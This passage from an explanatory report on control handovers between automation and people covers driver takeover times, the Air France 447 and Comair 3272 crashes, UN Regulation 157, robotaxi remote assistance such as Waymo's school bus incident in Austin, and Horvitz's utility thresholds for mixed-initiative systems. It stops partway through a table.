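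Much of this range has to do with how much time the drivers had. When experimenters compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over with the long one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can act from how fast they think they need to act. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first, so a longer takeover time may mean a more careful takeover.

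Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average. A visual task on a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds, probably because the driver's hands were free. In a few studies, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task.

Practice made drivers about a second faster at their second takeover. Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, so the overall average understates how long an unpracticed driver needs. A car owner may get their first urgent request after months of uneventful driving. The average also leaves out participants who never reacted, since they had no takeover time to record.

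Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without time pressure, such as those before a planned motorway exit. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to monitor the system or to read a newspaper. Drivers who were reading took longer to resume control, and their times varied more.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, report that drivers in the simulator took between 1.97 and 25.75 seconds to take back control, with a median of 4.56. Another 12 people, driving a Tesla Model S on English motorways, took between 1.21 and 15.41 seconds, with a median of 3.08.

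These drivers knew requests were coming, because the car asked them to hand over or resume control every 30 to 45 seconds. The researchers had also told them to comply only when they felt it was safe, so the 25.75 seconds is how long a driver may choose to take, which could be longer than the driver needed. A designer still has to allow for such a delay, since a car cannot easily detect whether a driver is being careful or has not understood the request.

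Both experiments stopped measuring when the driver took control or soon after. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied the following minute. They analysed data from 37 drivers in a motorway simulator at 70 mph. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds.

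For about the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, the drivers made few steering corrections. The number then rose sharply, and the steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. The drivers' gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds when the automation switched off because they had looked away, but their attention to the road was steadier when it switched off at regular intervals.

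The experiment doesn't show that drivers need 40 seconds' warning. Unsettled steering isn't necessarily dangerous, and most of these drivers could probably have braked for an obstacle much sooner. The two drives also differed in two ways, so comparing them can't separate the effects. The regular switch-offs were easier to predict, and the others always came when people were looking elsewhere.

Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, compare this result with a 2013 study by Christian Gold and colleagues, who suggested that drivers need at least seven seconds' warning. Gold's group studied how drivers returned their hands to the wheel and their eyes to the road and dealt with a situation ahead, whereas Merat's group measured how long drivers took to regain steady control of the car. A driver may deal with the situation within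 seven seconds but still be steering unevenly half a minute later, and would then be badly placed to handle a second surprise.

### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Participants can't be hurt in a simulator crash, so they may feel less need to hurry. This could explain why the Tesla drivers were about a second and a half faster than those in the simulator. But the Tesla drivers also had extra training, and they could take over with the wheel, the brake or a stalk, whereas the simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button.

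Other features of simulators make people look *more* capable than they are. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and a session is too short to build the trust that comes from months without a failure. Test drivers employed to watch for failures are an even poorer guide to how quickly ordinary drivers would respond. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads. Someone who bought a car to read on the way to work will not be watching for failures as closely.

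Newer studies measure more than reaction time. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) is still a simulator study, but it separately measures reaction time, the driver's own rating of the takeover and the objective quality of the driving, which makes it possible to identify drivers who react quickly but drive badly. It also relates each measure to the driver's situation awareness and spare mental capacity.

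*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) uses records of everyday driving, which reflect real risk and drivers' real habits. In many Level 2 takeovers, the driver decides to step in without a request from the system, so there is no request from which to measure a response time. The study instead measures the time between the driver's first action and the moment the automation disengaged. This describes what drivers do on the road, but it cannot be compared directly with a takeover time from a simulator.

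### The distance covered at 130 km/h

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres every second. If it keeps that speed until the driver acts, it covers these distances:

| Time | Distance | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 98 m | Average takeover time across 129 studies |
| 10 s | 361 m | Roughly when steering corrections began to rise in Merat and colleagues' simulator |
| 25.7 s | 928 m | Slowest takeover in the simulator without time pressure |

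A designer who allowed only the average time to take back control would give the driver less than 100 metres to react. Even with nearly a kilometre, the slowest driver would have no room left for the manoeuvre.

A safety limit should not be based on an average, because many drivers are slower. If a car allowed exactly the 3.08-second median from the Tesla experiment, about half of the takeovers would come too late, and the other half would leave little or no time for steering or braking. Eriksson and colleagues recommend designing for the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Furniture makers do the same with body sizes, but a chair that doesn't fit only causes discomfort. If a car's time budget is long enough for 95 per cent of takeovers, 50 out of every 1,000 will still be late.

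Zhang and colleagues found that in conditions where drivers took longer on average to take back control, their times also varied more, so the average gives some idea of how slow the slowest drivers may be. However, they decline to recommend a safe time budget on that basis, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

A long time budget also requires early information about the problem. To give ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h, the car needs data on the road 361 metres ahead. A map can supply this for a motorway exit or planned roadworks, but many car sensors cannot reliably identify a small object at that distance. The car has to brake or steer around such an object by itself, because the driver cannot take over in time.

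### Air France 447

Even several minutes may not be enough if the person taking over does not understand why the machine has stopped. On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the *pitot tubes*, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because it could not work without reliable speed readings.

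The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in a final report published in 2012.

| Time (UTC) | Time since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust; one co-pilot announces that he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds and that the flight controls have changed to "alternate law" |
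| 2:10:51 | 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the pilot flying keeps pulling the nose up |
| 2:11:42 (approx.) | 1 min 37 s | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 2:11:45 (approx.) | 1 min 40 s | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 2:12:17 (approx.) | 2 min 12 s | The pilot flying pushes the nose down, and the stall warning starts again |
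| 2:14:28 | 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

When the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the co-pilot took the controls within seconds, an excellent result by the usual measure of takeover time. He could have kept the aircraft safe by holding roughly the same pitch and thrust while the crew looked for the cause. Instead, his inputs took it up to nearly 38,000 feet, where it lost speed and stalled, and all 228 people on board died in the crash.

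The displays gave the crew little help in finding the cause. The speed indications dropped suddenly and at times disagreed. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a University of Southampton thesis, points out that no message connected the autopilot's disconnection with the frozen probes. The only message about speed gave a maximum of Mach 0.82, which could have led a pilot to think the aircraft was flying too fast.

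The *control law*, the set of rules by which the computers turn a pilot's commands into movements of the aircraft, had also changed to alternate law. In alternate law, Airbus's envelope protection no longer prevents a stall, and the aircraft responds more sharply when the pilot rolls it. The co-pilot therefore had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unfamiliar handling and without the stall protection he was used to. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

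The stall warning then misled them further. The computers reject angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable at that speed. The aircraft was stalled so deeply that its measured airspeed fell below this limit, and the warning stopped. When the pilot pushed the nose down, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, the readings became valid and the warning came back. To someone who had not recognised the stall, pushing the nose down would have seemed to cause the problem.

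Besides the handover, the BEA's findings include the co-pilot's inappropriate inputs and the crew's failure to identify the stall. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and kept control. Still, the accident shows that a person can take control promptly and have more than four minutes, yet not reach the third step of a takeover, which is to understand the situation.

### Warning early and in stages

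A crew can also run out of time because the autopilot hides a growing problem until it disconnects. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* describes the crash of Comair flight 3272, a small airliner descending towards Detroit on 9 January 1997 with 29 people on board. Ice had formed on its wings, and in a left turn the aircraft began to bank too steeply. The autopilot turned the control wheel to the right to correct this, but the bank kept increasing.

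The autopilot could command no more than 25 degrees of bank. The aircraft rolled past that angle, but the pilots heard no alarm until the bank exceeded 45 degrees and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled to 140 degrees, almost upside down. The pilots turned the wheel the right way within a second, faster than nearly all the average times in the driving studies, but could not recover. An alert at 25 degrees would have given them a chance to stop the turn and gain speed while the aircraft was still controllable.

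A machine can often give people time to prepare by telling them early that it will need to hand over control. Lu and de Winter observe that people who start a change of control themselves have usually prepared for it, whereas those who receive control from the machine may not have. For example, a car could show a message two minutes before a motorway exit so that the driver can put their phone away. It could sound the takeover request later, then add vibration if the driver has not responded.

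The experiments give some support to this approach. Drivers who could anticipate a request took over about half a second sooner. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when sound or vibration was added to a visual signal or replaced it, although few studies made this comparison. A warning that also showed where the hazard was did not make drivers faster, but Zhang and colleagues note that it might still help them choose the right action.

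Some early warnings will be unnecessary because the expected problem will disappear before the car reaches it. If most warnings are unnecessary, drivers will learn to ignore them. The car can reduce this problem by keeping early notices quiet and using the urgent signal only when the driver has to take over.

Designers can also adapt the handover to the driver. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) deals with varying the time budget instead of fixing it in advance. A car might warn a driver with a phone in one hand sooner than one who is watching the road, if its monitoring can detect the difference. The car could also keep partial control for a while, for example by handing over the steering gradually through the wheel. Zhou, Chai and colleagues, in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested a simpler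 version in a simulator, with control of the steering and pedals split equally between driver and car in a fixed ratio.

### When nobody responds

If the driver is asleep or ill, the car has to act on its own. United Nations Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, the same limit as the Level 3 mode in the BMW that van der Ploeg and colleagues examined. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

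The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and sets these main rules for it:

- For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over.
- For an unplanned event, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem.
- The car must keep driving while it waits for the driver, although it may slow down.
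- The request must escalate after no more than four seconds and include a warning that the driver can feel, unless the car is already standing still.
- If the driver does not take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.
- During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

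The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, and to brake or steer by itself when a collision is imminent. The driver therefore has at least ten seconds to respond before the manoeuvre, and the car must not rely on the driver to avoid a sudden obstacle during that time.

Suppose a car at 130 km/h requests a takeover, waits ten seconds without slowing and then brakes as hard as the manoeuvre normally allows. It travels 361 metres before braking and another 163 metres while stopping, for a total of 524 metres in about 19 seconds. The slowest driver in Eriksson and colleagues' simulator took 25.75 seconds to take over, by which time this car would have been standing still for almost seven seconds.

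Stopping is much better than driving into the roadworks, but it may leave the car standing in a motorway lane. The Honda in San Antonio and the broken-down trailer in Jiangxi were both standing in a lane when cars using driving assistance hit them. A minimal risk manoeuvre can therefore create the kind of hazard that another automated car and its inattentive driver may fail to detect.

Hazard lights and gradual braking give the traffic behind more warning than a sudden stop. The amended regulation also lets a suitably equipped car change lanes during the manoeuvre to reach the hard shoulder, if this reduces the risk. This works only if there is a shoulder and the car can still detect the traffic beside and behind it. If its sensors have failed, stopping where it is may be the safest option.

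The best manoeuvre depends on why the car needs the driver. If the automation is working well and the driver has not responded before an exit, driving on slowly to a safe stopping place is probably less dangerous than stopping in a lane. If the steering is failing, every extra metre adds risk. A rule that requires an immediate stop is easier to test, but it requires the same manoeuvre in both cases.

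The driver may also wake up halfway through the manoeuvre and grab the wheel while the car is braking in fast traffic. This is another unprepared handover, and the driver has less time to understand the situation than in the first. In a driverless car, nobody on board can take over, and once the car has stopped, a remote operator may need to help decide what it does next.

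## What goes wrong when a machine asks a distant person for help?

A driverless car that is unsure what to do can ask for *remote assistance* from a person in a distant office. In *remote driving*, by contrast, the person steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link.

A remote driver has to respond to the road continuously, so delay in the link is dangerous. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the findings, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. A remote assistant can tolerate more delay because the car's own software keeps steering and braking.

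Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. At Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, ordinary agents only give advice. The company's Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can also move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

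Suppose cones block a driverless car's lane. Its software finds no clearly permitted way forward, writes a question to a remote agent, and holds the car still while it waits. The agent opens the request, looks at the scene and answers. The software then checks the answer against the sensor data and either acts on it or rejects it.

Each step can fail. The software may assign high confidence to a wrong judgment and never send a question, or the car may wait for an answer in a dangerous place. The agent may answer wrongly, or answer correctly about a scene that has since changed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not watch its cars continuously. An agent therefore starts each request out of the loop and has to understand a street from a few camera views before answering.

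### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing, and the two stop arms on the driver's side were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus that shows these signals to stop.

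The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based on video evidence, describes what happened next. An empty oncoming Waymo robotaxi stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo on its right and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

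The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its report does not describe what was on the agent's screen. Waymo has said that agents can view live feeds from a car's exterior cameras. The bus was on the far side of the road, at least one lane from the Waymo, and the cars passing beside the bus may have briefly blocked the view. A still image or choppy video could also have shown the lights between flashes. The stop arms would have been easier to see because they stayed out the whole time, but they would have been small in a wide camera view.

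The other drivers may also have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, which would have been normal if the bus were not loading children.

Senator Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the signals were active throughout and even a delayed image should have shown them. Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. It objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan.

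### A question that was easy to get wrong

The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could apply to either part, so the software could not tell what the agent was denying. If the agent meant "this is not a school bus", images from the car's own cameras could probably have shown that the answer was wrong. The NTSB does not list the answers available to the agent, so it is unclear whether "I can't tell" was among them.

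The agent was also asked for a fact without being told what the car would do with it. An agent who had to approve the instruction "drive past this bus" might have checked the stop arms again. The wrong "No" sent the empty car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly.

### Why the car acted on the answer

Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice that the software may use or reject, and the other companies gave Senator Markey similar assurances. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Markey's office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on these assurances.

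A check of this kind could have worked as designed in Austin and still let the car go. Software can compare a suggested action with what the sensors detect to test whether it would lead to a collision. If no child was in the road, driving past the bus would pass that test. Stopping for a school bus is a precaution against a child who has not appeared yet. To apply it, the car would need to establish that the signals were active, which was the question it had sent to the remote person.

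Giving the agent's answer more weight than the software's own estimate may also have been statistically sound. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the car correctly estimates an 80 per cent chance that the signals are active in each of 1,000 such stops, and agents answer wrongly 2 per cent of the time. The signals are then active in 800 stops, and agents wrongly say "No" in 16 of them. In the other 200 stops, they correctly say "No" 196 times. Of the 212 "No" answers, 16 are wrong, or about one in 13.

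After a "No", the signals are therefore much more likely to be off than on. But a car that drove on each time would illegally pass a loading bus once in every 13 departures, which is far too often. The software has to consider how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. The risk is higher still if the agent relies on the same unclear picture that confused the software, because both are likely to make the same mistake.

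### Before and after the wrong answer

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for a different reason. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a feature that kept cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to this fault and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November.

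The Austin event happened eight weeks later. The NTSB's account suggests that the car stopped correctly and waited until the agent's answer allowed it to proceed, so removing the first fault could not have prevented this one. The account also suggests that Waymo should test a repair on the whole process, including the questions a waiting car sends and the answers it may get.

The violations continued after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen in Austin by late January, including at least four since the update. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another on 25 March. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*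 (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents occurred after the update, and Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Neither statement shows how many of the other incidents involved a remote agent.

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend a service once it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law. Waymo says it is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the school district reported reducing them. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so a fair comparison would need to count how many times each group met a stopped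 school bus.

### The power cut in San Francisco

Three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, Waymo cars in San Francisco got answers too late. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars stopping at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the junction, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

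Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park.

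Waymo does not say how many requests there were or how long the delays lasted, so its account cannot show how much of the gridlock its cars caused. It does show how a precaution can stop working as a fleet grows. One car waiting a minute for confirmation causes little trouble, but many cars waiting at neighbouring junctions obstruct other traffic and each other. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for an agent who handles each car's request separately.

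### How many vehicles can one person serve?

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines that one person can handle with a measure called *fan-out*. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to deal with it when it does need attention. The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

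Suppose a robotaxi runs for 600 seconds between questions, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each one. While the agent helps one car, 600 ÷ 30 = 20 others can drive unattended, so the fan-out, the number of cars one agent can handle, is 21.

This maximum assumes that the cars ask in perfect rotation. If all 21 ask at once, the eleventh waits five minutes and the last waits ten. Even on an ordinary day, questions come at irregular intervals. In a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly around these averages, a car waits about 95 seconds on average before the agent turns to it. With ten cars per agent, the wait falls to about 19 seconds, but the company is then paying for an agent who is idle more than half the time.

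A larger team copes better with irregular requests, but an event such as a power cut can still overwhelm it by making many vehicles ask for help at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each question took 30 seconds, 700 questions spread over an hour would keep the agents busy for only about a twelfth of that time. If the same 700 questions arrived at once, each agent would have ten to answer, and the last cars would wait four and a half minutes for their turn.

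Human Progress (2026) presents the ratio of agents to cars as evidence that Waymo's software handles the vast majority of situations without help. It contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. The ratio rules out someone secretly driving each car, but it is much weaker evidence of how often cars ask for advice. Seventy agents answering 30-second questions around the clock could handle about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the staffing would allow a question roughly every three miles. The true rate is probably much lower, but all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles need help.

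Fan-out also leaves out how well the person understands what each machine is doing. In a small study, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026, *FleetScape*) had six professional drone pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a headset that showed the fleet on a three-dimensional model of the site. The pilots could keep track of about five to ten drones. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts. A robotaxi agent always works by reacting to alerts, so interaction time has to include the time spent understanding an unfamiliar scene. If that adds 30 seconds per question, the fan-out in the example drops from 21 to 11.

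### When control moves between remote stations

Remote operators also hand control to one another, and the person taking over may use a console whose levers are set differently. On 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, an unmanned surveillance aircraft, near Nogales, Arizona. The ground station had two similar consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator.

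According to the NTSB's investigation, the pilot's console froze, and he switched control of the aircraft to the camera operator's console. Both consoles had a lever that adjusted the iris when the console controlled the camera, and the fuel supply when it controlled the aircraft. The camera operator had left the lever in a position that held the iris setting but cut off the fuel once the console controlled the aircraft, so the engine stopped.

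The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the link from the ground station, because the aircraft was programmed to climb and follow a set route if it lost contact. Without engine power it could not climb, and it crashed in a thinly populated area, hurting no one.

The procedure required the pilot to match the levers on the two consoles before switching, and he did not. The NTSB included this in the probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor who should have been present. Software could have compared the lever positions and blocked the transfer until they matched, which would have protected a pilot in a hurry. The programmed climb was a sensible response to a lost link, but it depended on everything else on the aircraft still working.

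Similar problems are starting to affect ships. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies on autonomous vessels. Operators on shore may control a ship in real time, or supervise it and intervene only when necessary. Some supervisors stay on standby until the ship's system requests help. Operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, had planned to adopt a non-mandatory code for autonomous ships in May 2026.

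An operator usually has more time to respond to a ship than to a car, but a ship cannot always wait safely for an answer, because wind and current keep moving it after the engines stop. *Manawanui* hit the reef before the officers on its bridge had worked out why it would not turn. An operator who had just connected from shore would have known even less about what the ship was doing.

### What would help?

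A remedy for wrong answers can make late answers worse, as the Austin and San Francisco cases show.

| Remedy | In Austin | In San Francisco | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better evidence and clearer questions | Might have prevented the wrong answer | Little effect on the backlog | Each answer may take longer |
| A second agent's opinion | Might have caught the error | Would have lengthened the queue | Doubles the agents' work |
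| Staying put when in doubt | Would have kept the car behind the stop arms | Contributed to the congestion | A stopped car can be a hazard |
| Extra staff for surges | No effect | Shorter delays | Agents are idle on most days |

Giving the agent better evidence is probably the easiest way to reduce wrong answers. The car could send several seconds of video from the camera with the best view, separate questions about the bus and its signals, and a description of what it will do after each answer. It could also mark any stop arms its software detects, but agents may come to rely on the marks and overlook whatever the software misses.

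A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. If each agent wrongly says "No" once in 50 times and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 2,500. Two agents looking at the same blurred picture will both be wrong much more often. Since every second opinion takes up another agent, a company would have to reserve them for questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, such as those involving a school bus.

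The right default depends on where the car is. Waiting for a school bus to leave does little harm, but waiting on a motorway can be dangerous, as Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) shows. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. After about two minutes, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull safely off the road if no agent responds, but that would not have been possible there.

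Hiring enough agents for the worst day would be expensive, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of questions. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed much the same information, that the traffic lights in the area were out. Waymo says it now sends its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. One message can then replace many separate questions, although a mistaken message would give every car that received it the wrong information. Agents could also answer the cars in the most dangerous positions first, instead of in the order the requests arrive.

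### The safety record of driverless services

None of the reported school bus violations led to a collision. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer that injure pedestrians.

These are Waymo's own figures, but the crash reports it has to file with NHTSA are consistent with them. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Most of the errors the reviewers attributed to Waymo involved too much caution, usually stopping in a bad place or for too long. Waymo wrote the reports, so they may favour its cars, but a rear-end collision leaves less room for interpretation than most crashes. The other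 US robotaxi services are much smaller and publish less, so the evidence does not support a similar judgement about them.

Remote agents can also help after a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Crash statistics miss some of the harm done by wrong or late answers, such as when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone or blocks a junction during a power cut. The cars in those statistics also had remote agents to call on. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the safety of the robotaxi and its remote agents should be judged together. Waymo's record is evidence about that combination at its present size and staffing. It would be a weaker guide to the service's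 safety if the company added cars much faster than agents, or gave the agents less time for each question.

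## Who should decide when control changes hands, and by what rule?

Any system that passes control between a person and a machine needs a rule for who may start the change, and when. The software in a robotaxi decides when to call a remote agent, so it doesn't call one when it is wrong but confident. In a car with lane centring, the driver mostly decides when control changes hands, but may be looking at a phone when a change is needed.

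Under human initiative, only the person may switch control, so they know why it changed. But a driver who is distracted, unconscious or wrong about the situation is unlikely to make the switch. Under machine initiative, only the machine may switch. It can act in a fraction of a second, but a person who sees it making a mistake cannot take control back. Under mixed initiative, either may switch, so each can make up for the other's failures but can also undo what the other has just done.

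### When the driver is late or mistaken

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine must sometimes take authority without a person's permission. They consider a driver who does nothing when the car ahead brakes hard, and a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car is coming up from behind. In both cases, the computer could warn the driver or act by itself.

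In the braking case, a warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, notices that the driver is not braking, and gets the driver to respond in time. Automatic braking depends only on the first two. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangers and 98 per cent of failures to brake, and that drivers respond to 70 per cent of warnings:

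warning: 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 = 65 per cent of accidents prevented

automatic braking: 0.95 × 0.98 = 93 per cent of accidents prevented

Whatever figures are assumed, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does, because it does not depend on the driver. It can also wait longer, which lets the computer collect more data and make fewer mistakes, whereas a late warning leaves the driver too little time to react.

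The computer will still sometimes brake when there is no danger. Suppose a car meets a million situations in which the driver is not braking, and only 100 of them are dangerous. If the computer recognizes 93 of the dangerous situations and mistakes a safe one for a dangerous one about once in 1,000 times, it brakes correctly 93 times and needlessly about 980 times. Needless braking is worse than an annoying false warning because it can get the car hit from behind.

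In the lane-change case, the computer can ignore the driver's steering for a while, which Inagaki and Sheridan call "hard protection". With "soft protection", it stiffens the wheel, but the driver can still push through. Hard protection, like hard limits in airliners, works best when the computer is right, but when the computer is wrong, it could stop a driver from swerving around an obstacle when there is no other way to avoid it.

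Inagaki and colleagues compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator. Warnings did too little for drivers who disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept hard protection, which blocks a driver's action and cannot be overridden, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so acceptance on real roads might well be lower. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want. They favour soft protection, which lets the driver override the system.

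Inagaki and Sheridan's argument conflicts with a long-standing principle of automation design that the human must have final authority. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic likewise requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that people sometimes have too little time to use their authority, and that it may be unwise to blame them for an accident just because they had it. This is convincing for the last second before a collision, but less so for a lane change, because the driver may have seen something the computer has missed.

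### How sure should the machine be?

Whether 980 needless brakings are too many depends on how much harm each one does and how much harm the other 93 prevent. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a general rule for this kind of choice. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he illustrates his ideas with LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings.

Suppose such a program reads an incoming email and could open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The user may or may not want that. There are four possible outcomes, and the designer gives each a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the user. The values here are invented:

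| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Program does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of each choice is:

acting: p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 0.1

doing nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1.0

When the user wants the appointment, acting gains 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. When the user does not, acting loses 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. Acting is therefore better when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss, which gives the threshold:

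p* = loss ÷ (gain + loss) = 0.9 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.6

The program should act only if its confidence is above 60 per cent. This threshold rises with the harm a mistake would do and falls with the value of a success.

The same rule applies to the braking example. Of the 1,073 times the computer brakes, braking is needed 93 times, or about 9 per cent. Braking therefore makes sense only if the benefit of preventing one accident outweighs the harm of about ten and a half needless brakings. That is plausible if the accident would probably kill someone and the needless braking is brief. It is harder to defend on a crowded motorway, where sudden braking may cause a crash.

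### Asking first

The program can also ask the user. Suppose that asking has a utility of 0.9 if the user wants the appointment, because answering takes a moment, and 0.8 if the user does not, because the interruption was pointless. There are now two thresholds:

| Probability that the user wants it | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 29 per cent | Do nothing |
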